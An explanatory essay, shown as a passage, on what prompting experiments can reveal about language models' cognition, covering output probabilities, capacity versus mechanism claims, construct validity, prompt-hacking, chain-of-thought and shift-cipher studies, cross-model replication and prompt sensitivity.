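# Prompting as behavioural science: what inputs and outputs can show about how language models think

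## What is a prompting experiment, and what could it show?

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. In a prompting experiment, researchers vary the text they give to such a model in a planned way and measure its replies, or the probabilities behind them. Researchers have used these experiments to study, for example, whether models can reason or keep track of what a character in a story believes. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens the approach to behavioural psychology. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal components, is the counterpart of neuroscience.

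Researchers disagree about how much prompting can reveal of what goes on inside a model. Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend prompting as a behavioural science in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote when introducing a 2025 study of one model's internal circuits that there are limits to what one can learn "just by talking to an AI model". Both positions may be right, because the same reply can be ample evidence for one claim and almost none for a stronger one. A model that answers "95" to "36 + 59" can illustrate the difference, but it helps to know first how the model produces that answer.

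### From text to probabilities

Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokeniser that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place:

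p(next token | text so far)

The bar means "given". The probabilities add up to 1, and they change whenever the text so far changes, which is why statisticians call this a conditional distribution. After "36 + 59 =", a model might give 0.90 to "95", 0.06 to "85" and 0.04 to "94". (These figures are invented, and a real model spreads a little probability over many thousands of other tokens.)

To turn this distribution into text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Picking at random, in proportion to the probabilities, is called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 2 the chance of "95" in the example drops from 90% to 68%, and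 at T = 0.5 it rises above 99%. As T approaches 0, the program ends up picking the most likely token every time. So the same model can get this sum right nearly always or about two times in three, depending on the temperature, which is not part of the model. Holtzman and Tan argue that only a model together with a prompt and a rule for picking tokens makes up a complete system that can be evaluated.

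Training determines the distribution. Developers start with a network whose parameters, or weights, are random numbers, and repeatedly adjust them so that the network gets better at predicting the next token across a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text without any particular tendency to be helpful. Given "What is 36 + 59?", a base model may well continue with "What is 48 + 27?", since such questions often appear together on worksheets. To make an instruction-tuned model, developers train the base model further on examples of instructions and suitable responses, and usually also on human raters' judgements of which outputs are better. Reasoning models have had additional training to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

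### What a researcher can observe

The word "prompt" once had a narrower sense. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reports that the researchers who introduced GPT-3 counted only "llama" as the prompt in "Translate English to French: llama" and called the rest a task description. Researchers now use the word for the entire text that the model receives. This wider sense suits experiments better, because every part of that text conditions the model's output distribution, including instructions and formatting that chat service users never see.

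With many commercial models, outsiders can see only the replies. They can still estimate the distribution of replies by asking the same question repeatedly. If 90 replies out of 100 are "95", the estimated probability of that reply is 90%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that researchers can also compare the spread of these replies with the spread of answers among human participants.

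Some interfaces report output probabilities too, so a single run gives the probability of an answer, even one that the model would hardly ever give. Researchers often convert the probability p of a token to its surprisal, −log p. In the example, "95" has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and "85" has one of 4.06 bits. For a longer continuation, researchers multiply the probabilities of its tokens or add their surprisals. They can use this to compare two sentences without asking the model about them.

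The fullest access to a model includes its weights and its activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a text. Outsiders have this access only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) observe in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that, for many of the leading systems, people outside the company can study only behaviour.

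Holtzman and Tan's definition of prompting covers output text and output probabilities, but not reading or altering activations. That is a reasonable boundary, but it groups together two rather different measures. Shah and colleagues warn that a close match between model and human behaviour under one measure may weaken or vanish under another, so each finding is about a model's behaviour under a particular measure.

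### Four claims about one answer

"Cognition", in what follows, means the representations and processes that lie between a model's input and its output. This is close to the founding idea of cognitive science, which treats the mind as a system that represents and transforms information, and it leaves open whether a model understands or experiences anything. Someone who sees the answer "95" might go on to make any of these claims:

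- A regularity claim: with this prompt and these settings, this model usually outputs "95".
- A capacity claim: the model can add two-digit numbers.
- A mechanism claim: the model reaches 95 by a particular internal process, such as adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.
- A mental-state claim: the model believes that 36 and 59 make 95.

To establish the regularity, a researcher only has to run the prompt repeatedly, or look once at the model's output probabilities, and record the exact prompt, model version and temperature. Anyone with access to the same model can then check it.

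### From a regularity to a capacity

The model may have memorised "36 + 59 = 95" from its training text. To support the claim that it can add, researchers have to vary the question. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so they could test every one, then write the numbers as words or put the sum in a story about apples.

A high average over all these questions still doesn't quite prove that a model has the ability being tested. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models answered pairs of equivalent questions about chains of "in front of" and "behind" relations. On chains of length 4, GPT-4.1 answered 98.3% of questions correctly and got both members of a pair right 97.0% of the time. On chains of length 1,024, its accuracy was 73.1%, but it got both members right in only 56.8% of pairs. In nearly a third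 of the pairs, it answered one version correctly and failed the other, as if it could add 36 to 59 but not 59 to 36. Agreement between paired answers doesn't prove ability either, since a weak model can be consistently wrong. Researchers need to measure both accuracy and agreement over a stated range of difficulty.

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on one occasion under the demands of a particular test. A child may fail a test because she misunderstood the question. Similarly, the base model that responded to "What is 36 + 59?" with another question might give "95" a probability of 0.90 after "36 + 59 =". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a critique of arguments that dismiss mentality in language models, applies the distinction to a well-known failure, counting the letter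 r in "strawberry". If the tokeniser splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model has no direct access to the letters, so its failure is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count.

The distinction is easy to abuse, because someone defending a model can blame any failure on the test. It is useful when the excuse leads to a prediction we can test. If tokenization caused the failure, the model should do better when the letters are separated by spaces. If it does no better, that explanation becomes much less plausible.

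A related worry is that the questions measure something other than addition that happens to produce right answers. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the concept to psychological testing, where properties such as personality cannot be verified directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise treats a model's capability as a quantity that cannot be measured directly the way height can. A test's validity is better supported if its scores rise and fall across models with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), and track scores on tests of unrelated abilities less closely (discriminant validity). If scores on an addition test followed scores on a test of obeying format instructions, and had little to do with scores on other addition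 tests, the addition test would probably be measuring obedience to format.

Psychologists do not agree on what makes a test valid, and the disagreement bears directly on what prompting can deliver. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts:

- Borsboom's causal account requires that the ability really exists in the test-taker and causes the scores.
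- The inferential account of Messick and Kane asks whether evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score.
- Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account, from 1955, defines an ability by its place in a network of relations to other abilities and to observable tasks.

On the causal account, replies alone cannot establish a capacity, because the claim includes a cause inside the model. Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for language models, partly because interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, and not for anything as broad as reasoning. On that account, prompting experiments could support a capacity claim by themselves if they tested the whole network of relations that defines the capacity. Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have a network rich enough to fix their meaning. Freiesleben replies that extra tests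 are easy to run on a model. That reply seems right but limited, because the best-developed networks describe human abilities, and Freiesleben concedes that reasoning may relate differently to other abilities in a language model.

### From a capacity to a mechanism

A claim that a system has a capacity does not specify the procedure it uses. The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard explanation in a 1982 book on vision, which separates three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. His example was a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, partly because the total should not depend on the order in which goods are rung up. The algorithmic level covers the representation and the procedure, such as decimal digits with carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as cogs or transistors.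 Two registers that always give the same totals may therefore use different procedures, and a child adding with a pencil may use the same procedure as one of them.

Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. At the computational level, they start from the training objective, predicting the next token, and expect models to do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. As they expected, when GPT-4, a model from 2023, was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. They place artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level. Keller and Eisenmann note that engineers already understand the chips underneath well. Holtzman and Tan consider prompting strongest at the computational level and interpretability strongest at the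 implementation level, with both contributing to the algorithmic level in between.

The claim that the model carries the one is algorithmic, and behaviour can provide evidence about it. A procedure that sometimes dropped the carry would turn 36 + 59 into 85. If most of a model's wrong answers were ten too low, and these errors occurred only on sums that need a carry, they would support the carrying hypothesis. But another procedure might produce the same errors, and correct answers provide almost no evidence about which procedure the model used. Shah and colleagues state the general rule that reproducing a pattern of behaviour does not identify the mechanism that generates it. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, concluded that three mid-sized models add by manipulating numbers laid out along a helix, a method that correct sums alone would not reveal.

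For more direct evidence, researchers turn to the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from them, for instance whether a sum needs a carry. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) warns that a powerful probe may learn to compute the property instead of reading it from the activations, and that the model may not use the information a probe decodes. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can steer the model, which means changing the activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes such a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. When the researchers altered the output of an internal component that adds numbers, the model named a different month in reply to "What month is sixteen months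 after August?" They had to push the activations to many times their natural size, and they call their account incomplete for that reason.

### From a mechanism to a mental state

If a model believes that 36 and 59 add up to 95, it should do more than output "95". It should reject 85 when a user proposes it, and it should work out that 90 euros will not buy two books priced at 36 and 59. Researchers can test all of this by prompting, and inconsistent answers would count against the claim that the model has the belief. If the answers are consistent, philosophers can still disagree about whether it does, and testing more sums will not resolve the disagreement. For some philosophers, a belief is little more than such a pattern of behaviour. Others require an internal state that produces the pattern in the right way, which makes evidence from probes and steering essential. The dispute is old.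 Van Duijn and colleagues recall that Alan Turing proposed a behavioural test for thinking machines in 1950, and that John Searle argued thirty years later that no amount of behavioural success could settle the matter.

To claim that a model believes something, researchers therefore need a theory of what a belief is as well as data, but they seldom supply one. Readers tend to rely instead on their experience with people. Freiesleben argues that when people hear a word like "reasoning" applied to a model, they understand it as they would for a person and infer a whole set of related abilities that nobody has tested.

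## Is prompting a science or only trial and error?

People who build products on language models spend a lot of time rewording prompts until the output looks right. Researchers who study the models also reword prompts, and sometimes keep only the version that worked. The two activities can look identical from outside, and Holtzman and Tan complain that their colleagues often frown on prompting as "alchemy". They think this is a category error. They argue that prompting is a behavioural science, starting from the idea that a language model is like a new kind of organism, which people train rather than program.

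### Prompt science and prompt engineering

In their preprint, Holtzman and Tan define prompt engineering as the search for the wording that works best for one model, task and dataset. The engineer often searches by brute force and doesn't try to understand why the best prompt works. Prompt science uses a model's inputs to discover and confirm regularities in its output distribution. Some of this work is exploratory, with researchers trying new kinds of prompt to see whether anything unexpected happens. The rest consists of what Holtzman and Tan call prompting studies, which vary prompts systematically to test a hypothesis.

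Holtzman and Tan place great importance on exploration. Nobody designed most of what language models can do, so nobody has a complete list of hypotheses to check. Researchers need a way to stumble on behaviour that seemed unlikely, because earlier models weren't capable of it, but that proves predictable once found. Holtzman and Tan suggest that if we met an intelligent alien species, we would learn things by playing card games with them that would be hard to learn by dissection.

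But exploration on its own supports only weak conclusions. *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (Trott, 2023) discusses the screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that filled social media that winter. Trott argues that a single screenshot can be informative but can prove or refute only the narrowest hypotheses. Both enthusiasts and sceptics were nevertheless treating screenshots as proof. Part of the problem was that hardly anyone had stated a hypothesis in enough detail to know what would count against it.

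As a safeguard, Holtzman and Tan require prompt science to make falsifiable claims, ones that an experiment could show to be wrong. Their example is the claim that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. The requirement is sensible, but it doesn't separate science from engineering. An engineer who reports that a certain prompt scores 78% on a certain test has also made a falsifiable claim. That report lacks a comparison that isolates which part of the prompt is responsible for the score, and a prediction about where else it should work. Holtzman and Tan's example is also vague about scope, since it names neither the models nor the benchmarks.

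The conference version, from the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025, omits these definitions but covers limits more fully. In it, Holtzman and Tan accept that prompting is useless on models that don't command language well enough to respond to instructions, and that it is poorly suited to questions about processing below the level of words. They also warn that researchers can fool themselves by confusing their own understanding of a word with the model's. In the corresponding passage of the preprint, they are more confident and see "no sacrifice in scientific rigor" in working with ordinary language. The warning seems closer to the truth, because people read so much into a word like "reasoning".

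### Borrowing from experimental psychology

*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar programme a year before Holtzman and Tan. It too calls for studying models through the relation between inputs and outputs, partly because behavioural methods work on models of any size, including commercial ones. The paper distinguishes this from benchmarking, which mostly serves to compare and improve scores. In machine psychology, researchers look for patterns of success and failure that hint at how a model gets its answers, so that they can predict what it will do in cases they haven't tried.

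Holtzman and Tan see "productive vagueness" as an advantage of language, because a loosely worded hypothesis can match a loose understanding, whereas Hagendorff and colleagues want a precise hypothesis from the start. Such a hypothesis predicts that the model should show behaviour Y if it has some ability or representation X, and behaviour Z otherwise. The researcher then uses control conditions to check whether anything other than X could produce Y. Failing to see Y doesn't rule out X, because of the gap between competence and performance.

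One experiment in their review illustrates the method. Dasgupta and colleagues gave models some logic problems with familiar, believable content and others with unbelievable or abstract content. The models, like people, reasoned more accurately about the believable ones. A system that applied only the rules of logic would have done equally well on both, so the result is evidence that the models do not reason by those rules alone.

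Their review also warns that such findings go out of date quickly. Earlier models often showed human-like biases on classic problems from the psychology of judgement, but these biases have largely disappeared in later models. The later models may reason better, or their training text may have included the classic problems and their answers. Running the classic problems again can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing models on new problems with the same structure would help.

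### The charge of prompt-hacking

Holtzman and Tan use the word "alchemy" for what critics think of prompting. Critics they cite make the more precise accusation that prompting invites a version of p-hacking.

Scientists commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If a researcher runs 20 independent analyses and there is no real effect, the probability that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who publishes that one without reporting the other 19 is p-hacking, and psychologists blame it for many findings that later failed to replicate.

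In *Prompting Considered Harmful* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris worries that what she calls prompt-hacking is causing AI research to have its own replication crisis. Even with good intentions, researchers may try dozens or hundreds of prompts without reporting how many failed. They may also not check whether a slightly different wording, another model or a second run would change the result. Morris suggests that journals should ask for the discarded prompts as well as the successful ones, and that researchers might register their prompts in advance. Her best-known recommendation, phasing prompting out, applies to how people operate AI products. Researchers still need prompting experiments to measure, for example, how strongly a model reacts to a misplaced comma.

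Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, add the term "PARKing" for adjusting prompts until they produce an outcome the researcher already had in mind. Their advice to people tempted to use language models for data analysis is mostly "just don't do it".

Holtzman and Tan treat this as an objection to prompt science, but Kosch and Feger are writing about models as instruments for analysing other data. The difference matters because the correct answer about other data doesn't depend on the model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) constructed a clear example in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They had models classify peer reviews from 2020 as written by humans or by AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the correct share of AI reviews is zero, and any prompt that yields a substantial share is wrong.

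Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how easily researchers could go wrong in this way. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. A dishonest researcher who chose among the models and a handful of paraphrased prompts could have got a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and could have reversed the direction of 68.3% of the true effects. Even with the best models, honest researchers making reasonable choices would still have reached a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses.

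The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in that risk. No style of prompt was reliably safer than the others, so careful wording gave little protection. But a researcher who tried enough combinations of model and wording could still get the desired answer for almost any single hypothesis.

These are good reasons to distrust a model as a research assistant. Whether they also apply to experiments about the model itself depends on what those experiments are meant to show. Holtzman and Tan base much of their argument on a few famous experiments of this kind.

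### Few-shot learning

Their boldest premise is that prompting first unlocked "nearly every major capability" of language models. The first example is few-shot learning. In 2020 Brown and colleagues, who introduced GPT-3, reported that the model could do a new task when its prompt included a few solved examples, without any change to its weights. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that nobody had explicitly trained the model to do this.

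*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports how the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a successor of GPT-3, changed with the number of examples in the prompt. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, the model got 17.7% right with no examples, 33.7% with two and 33.8% with eight. On GSM8K, a harder set, it got 10.4%, 15.6% and 15.6%.

So the first two examples produced almost all of the gain, and the next six added very little. This makes more sense if the examples mainly show the model what sort of question is coming and what an answer should look like than if they teach it arithmetic. Min and colleagues tested this more directly in 2022 by giving the examples random labels, as if someone had marked film reviews "positive" or "negative" without reading them. The random labels often reduced performance only slightly.

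The regularity therefore held up, since examples in the prompt do improve results, but the natural interpretation, that the model learns the task from correct examples, needed serious revision. The evidence for revising it came from another prompting experiment, which is a point in favour of Holtzman and Tan. Explaining where the ability comes from took other methods. Hagendorff and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues that traced few-shot learning to features of the training data, such as items that appear in clusters rather than evenly. To establish this kind of link, researchers have to vary the training data as well as the prompts. Such training experiments are part of machine psychology as Hagendorff and colleagues define it, but fall outside Holtzman and Tan's definition of prompting.

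### "Let's think step by step"

In 2022 Wei and colleagues found that models did better on mathematics when the examples in the prompt included worked solutions. Kojima and colleagues then replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step."

They first gave the model a question followed by the sentence, and the model wrote out its reasoning. They then fed the question and the reasoning back in with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first correctly formatted item in the continuation as the answer. In the comparison condition, a phrase like "The answer is" came straight after the question, so the model had to answer at once. The program always picked the most likely token.

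Kojima and colleagues ran most of the comparisons twice, once with an answer phrase tailored to the type of question and once with a plain "The answer is". Some of their results for text-davinci-002, in percent correct, were:

| Test | Tailored phrase: without → with the sentence | Plain phrase: without → with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (several steps) | 17.7 → 78.7 | 22.7 → 79.3 |
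| GSM8K (several steps) | 10.4 → 40.7 | 12.5 → 40.5 |
| AddSub (simple sums) | 72.2 → 69.6 | 77.0 → 74.7 |
| Coin Flip (tracking a coin) | 12.8 → 91.4 | 53.8 → 87.8 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, general knowledge) | 12.7 → 54.8 | 54.3 → 52.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 68.8 → 64.6 | 72.6 → 64.0 |

The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K barely depend on the answer phrase, and simple sums, which don't need intermediate steps, show no gain. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, improved from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith with the same sentence. The sentence contains no information about arithmetic, so the model must already have had what it needed to solve the additional problems, and the earlier tests had underestimated it. Eight worked examples raised the MultiArith score further, to 93.0%, but they also supply a method, so it is harder to tell how much the model contributed.

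On StrategyQA, the baseline score in the tailored column was 12.7%. Random guessing would get about half of the yes/no questions right, so this score suggests that the model often failed to produce a usable "yes" or "no". With the plain phrase, the baseline was 54.3%, and thinking step by step made the score slightly worse. Kojima and colleagues reported no gain in commonsense reasoning, though the tailored column alone could suggest that the sentence more than quadruples a model's ability to answer such questions.

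Two years later the sentence seemed to have stopped working. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested it on six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with 150 hand-checked questions from each of five benchmarks. On average, accuracy changed by 0%. Each condition had 4,500 answers across all the models and questions, enough to detect a gain of roughly two percentage points.

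The experiments compared different things, so this is not a plain failure to replicate. Kojima and colleagues compared reasoning to an immediate answer. Vaugrante and colleagues let the models write freely in both conditions and asked only that the final answer follow a marker, and many models by then reasoned without being told to. GPT-4o wrote 531 characters on average without the sentence and 931 with it. The choice of questions also matters. None of the five benchmarks was MultiArith or GSM8K, and two were StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA, where the original experiment had found no dependable gain either. Vaugrante and colleagues refute the general tip that adding this sentence makes a language model more accurate, but not the narrower finding that writing out intermediate steps helped certain models with multi-step arithmetic.

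It also had a large influence. *Semantic Deception* (2025) traces the chain of thought that reasoning models write back to prompts like "reason step-by-step". OpenAI designed o1-preview to spend more time thinking before it responds, and DeepSeek rewarded its R1 models during training for putting their thinking in a marked section before the answer. Holtzman and Tan complain that once prompting discoveries succeed, they tend to get a new name, in this case "inference-time compute", and nobody credits prompting any more.

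They have a point, but the history is more complicated than they suggest. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) also includes Galactica, a 2022 model for scientific text, among the forerunners of reasoning models. Galactica's developers introduced a marked working space for step-by-step reasoning, so at least one group was giving models room to reason by means other than a clever prompt at about the same time. Prompting probably sped up the arrival of reasoning models, but it's hard to know by how much.

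### Shift ciphers

Holtzman and Tan's best example of science by prompting is a pair of studies. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues explored an early version of GPT-4 and reported surprising abilities, such as writing a small 3D game from scratch. Thomas McCoy and colleagues then examined where such models fail in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), using shift ciphers as their running example.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Counting back the same number of places decodes the message. The procedure is the same for every shift, so a system that had learned the general procedure should decode shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well.

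McCoy and colleagues had reason to expect otherwise because, like Ku and colleagues in the letter-counting test, they started from next-token prediction and asked which problems that task should make hard. People on the internet use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, so models see plenty of it in training, but hardly anyone uses a shift of 12. According to Holtzman and Tan's summary, the model handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common online, and did drastically worse on others. It could also decode a cipher that it had trouble encoding.

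Frequency in the training text explains the peak at 13 much better than the idea that models lose count over longer distances. A shift of 13 is halfway round the 26-letter alphabet, as far from the starting letter as possible, so if models were losing count, it should be among the hardest shifts. McCoy and colleagues also tested their predictions on ten further tasks.

The experiment shows that the general claim "the model can decode shift ciphers" is false for the systems tested, even though anyone who tried only rot-13 would have believed it. The experiment doesn't identify the mechanism. A model might have memorised common ciphers as if they were a foreign language, or it might apply a general procedure unreliably and do better on familiar ciphers.

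Prabhakar and colleagues studied this question in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) by asking models to decode single words, such as "FDW" with a shift of 3, which gives "CAT". They used such a simple task to separate the effects of memorisation and reasoning when models work step by step. According to the summary in *Semantic Deception*, they explain the models' behaviour as a noisy kind of reasoning that is probabilistic and influenced by memorisation. If that is right, the models did reason, but how well they did so also depended on what was common in their training text.

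The cipher work also helps answer the complaint that prompting lacks mathematical formalism. McCoy and colleagues had no equations for what happens inside the network, but they had a theory about the effects of training, and it led to a prediction that most people would not have made and that could easily have failed. This is a better answer than Holtzman and Tan's, which is that plant breeders produced the crops they wanted long before anyone understood genetics. That analogy defends prompting as a craft more than as a science.

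### Are the famous discoveries a fair sample?

Few-shot learning, step-by-step reasoning and shift ciphers are all real findings, but Holtzman and Tan chose these cases because they had succeeded, so they don't show that prompting reliably produces real findings. Judging its reliability would require knowing how many prompting results looked just as good at first but did not hold up.

Besides step-by-step prompting, Vaugrante and colleagues tested four other published effects: telling the model that it is an expert, adding an emotional appeal such as "This is very important to my career", repeating the question, and the reported tendency of models to give worse answers to users who seem uneducated. Of these, only repeating the question made a significant difference, and only on the two Llama 3 models. Knowledge at Wharton describes a separate test of expert roles by Wharton's Generative AI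 Labs, which used six models and graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. The roles brought no consistent gain and in some cases made the answers worse, although the leading chatbot companies often recommend them.

These techniques aren't a random sample either. Vaugrante and colleagues expected them to fail, and most are closer to engineering tips than to tests of a theory. Still, some of them were backed by higher scores on standard benchmarks, just as the successes were, so such scores can't be enough by themselves.

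Counting discoveries can also make prompting look like a better research method than it is, because people normally find out what a text-based system can do by giving it text and reading what comes back. Even a team that invents a new training method must prompt the resulting model to find out what the method achieved. Prompting would therefore play a part in discovering nearly every capability even if it were a mediocre method. Developers had to build and train GPT-3 before Brown and colleagues could discover few-shot learning in it.

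Constitutional AI, the remaining case study in Holtzman and Tan's paper, can be credited to prompting only loosely. In this technique, developers prompt a model to criticise and revise its own answers using written principles, and then train it on the revised answers. The technique needs prompting, but mainly to produce training data. If this revealed anything about models, it was that their revisions were good enough to train on, which many researchers had doubted.

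Holtzman and Tan argue that prompting is an efficient way to investigate models. They admit that this is hard to prove directly, so they offer their list of breakthroughs as evidence. The list shows that prompting can produce knowledge, but it gives no success rate. It also can't show that prompting works better than studying activations and circuits, because fewer people have worked on those, and for less time at this scale.

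### What the best prompt shows

Holtzman and Tan answer the charge of prompt-hacking by arguing that the real issue is "insufficient prompt optimization". If a better prompt gets better results, those results show what the model and prompt can do together, much as engineers measure a program's speed on particular hardware.

This is a good reply for some claims. If a(p) is a model's accuracy with prompt p, the claim that the model *can* solve a certain kind of problem is about the largest value of a(p). One successful prompt is enough to support it, however many others fail. The reply is even stronger when someone claims that a model *can't* do something, since a poor score with one prompt may only reflect a poor prompt. Anyone who tested text-davinci-002 on MultiArith without the step-by-step sentence would have underestimated its accuracy by 61 percentage points.

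Luck can inflate even claims about the best case. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each on a different set of 100 questions. The best score will be about 79% on average. To find out whether the top-scoring prompt is really better than the others, the researcher has to test it again on new questions.

There also has to be a limit on what the prompt may contain. A prompt that includes the answer will produce perfect results, and "the system of model and prompt" will have the capability. That is fine for an engineer, but a researcher who wants to learn about the model has to ask what the prompt supplied. This is why a sentence with no mathematical content was so informative.

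The reply fails altogether for claims about what a model typically does. These claims concern the average of a(p) over the prompts that people actually use, or over some other stated range, and optimisation pushes the result away from that average. For example, Li and colleagues tried 11 emotional appeals and reported a relative improvement of 115% on one benchmark. Vaugrante and colleagues found that this figure depended on picking the most effective appeal. When they averaged the original study's figures over all the appeals, the improvement was 4.42% on that benchmark and 2.58% overall. Someone who wants the best performance from a model might reasonably care about the best appeal, provided it still works on new questions. But most readers would take the 115% figure as evidence that models respond to emotional language, and for that purpose it is badly misleading.

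Many of the most interesting claims about model cognition are about how a model typically behaves, for example that it has a certain bias or personality, or favours one political party. Some prompt can almost always produce the opposite behaviour, so optimising prompts further makes the evidence for these claims worse. Researchers can get better evidence by choosing the range of prompts beforehand and reporting all the results, much as Morris proposed.

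### Do findings carry over to other models?

Trott takes seriously the worry that studying language models is a waste of effort because they change so fast. Researchers published thousands of papers about BERT, the leading model of 2019, and within a few years GPT-3 had replaced it. Holtzman and Tan reply that the main prompting methods, including few-shot examples and chain of thought, have worked across families of sufficiently large models. They add that testing a result on other models is useful because it separates fundamental capabilities from the quirks of one system.

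Thomas and colleagues turned this filter into a procedure. Registering a study in advance normally works because the data don't exist yet. But a researcher can get data from a language model in seconds, and so can try out many versions of a study before registering one. They therefore propose that researchers commit to a prompt, settings and analysis, then run the study on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody could have experimented on beforehand.

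The researchers tested the idea on the peer reviews from 2020 and on a set of food diaries in which people were equally likely to have eaten less on the first or the second of two days. They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In their own registered trial, 7 combinations had produced false results on the previous model, and 6 of those did not produce one on the next model, Grok 4.20.

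The figure for the diaries is weak evidence that the effects of a particular wording are specific to one model. Thomas and colleagues used 100 pairs of days and counted a result as false if the model picked the second day in at least 53% of cases. A model that guessed at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so about 69% of chance results would disappear on the next model anyway. The procedure is still worth using, since its purpose is to filter out lucky results. The reviews don't have this problem, because an accurate model would label none of them as AI-written.

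In both tasks, more than a quarter of the false results did carry over. Models from different companies learn from similar text and may share the same mistakes, so agreement between them is some evidence for a finding but far from proof.

A result that doesn't carry over to another model is harder to interpret when the model itself is the object of study. If a prompt finds AI-written reviews in 2020 with one model and not with the next, at least one of the models has misclassified the reviews. But if one model does poorly on a shift of 12 and its successor doesn't, both results may be correct, because the models are different. To tell whether the models really differ or the first result was wrong, researchers have to repeat the experiment on the old model. That is always possible with open weights, but with a commercial model it depends on whether the company still offers the same version.

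## How much do answers depend on the wording of the prompt and the method of scoring?

Rewording a prompt can also make a result disappear, even when the model stays the same. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when the wording or layout of a prompt changes but its meaning doesn't. If a model solves a puzzle with one wording and fails with another, a single score is poor evidence about whether it can reason. The first large-scale measurements, in 2023 and 2024, found enormous effects, but later work traced many of them to how researchers had scored the answers.

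### Colons, spaces and synonyms

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested changes that hardly any human reader would care about, such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after a label. They generated equivalent prompt layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. One task was to decide whether a short passage involved a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. On this task, LLaMA-2-7B, a small open-weight model, was right 4.3% of the time when the prompt used the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% of the time when the two colons were removed.

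Sclar and colleagues tested ten random prompt layouts on each task and found a median gap of 7.5 percentage points between the best and worst scores. The gap persisted with bigger models, more solved examples in the prompt and instruction tuning. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points across 320 layouts. Testing more layouts can't narrow the gap, so these figures indicate how badly an unlucky choice of layout could mislead, and the usual error is smaller.

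Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, instead changed the wording of instructions, testing 20 models on 39 tasks. For most of the tasks, GPT-3.5 wrote around 200 paraphrases of the instruction, and people removed those that changed its meaning. One task was to write a word that doesn't contain a given letter. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average, but raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL, a bigger version of the same model, by 46 points.

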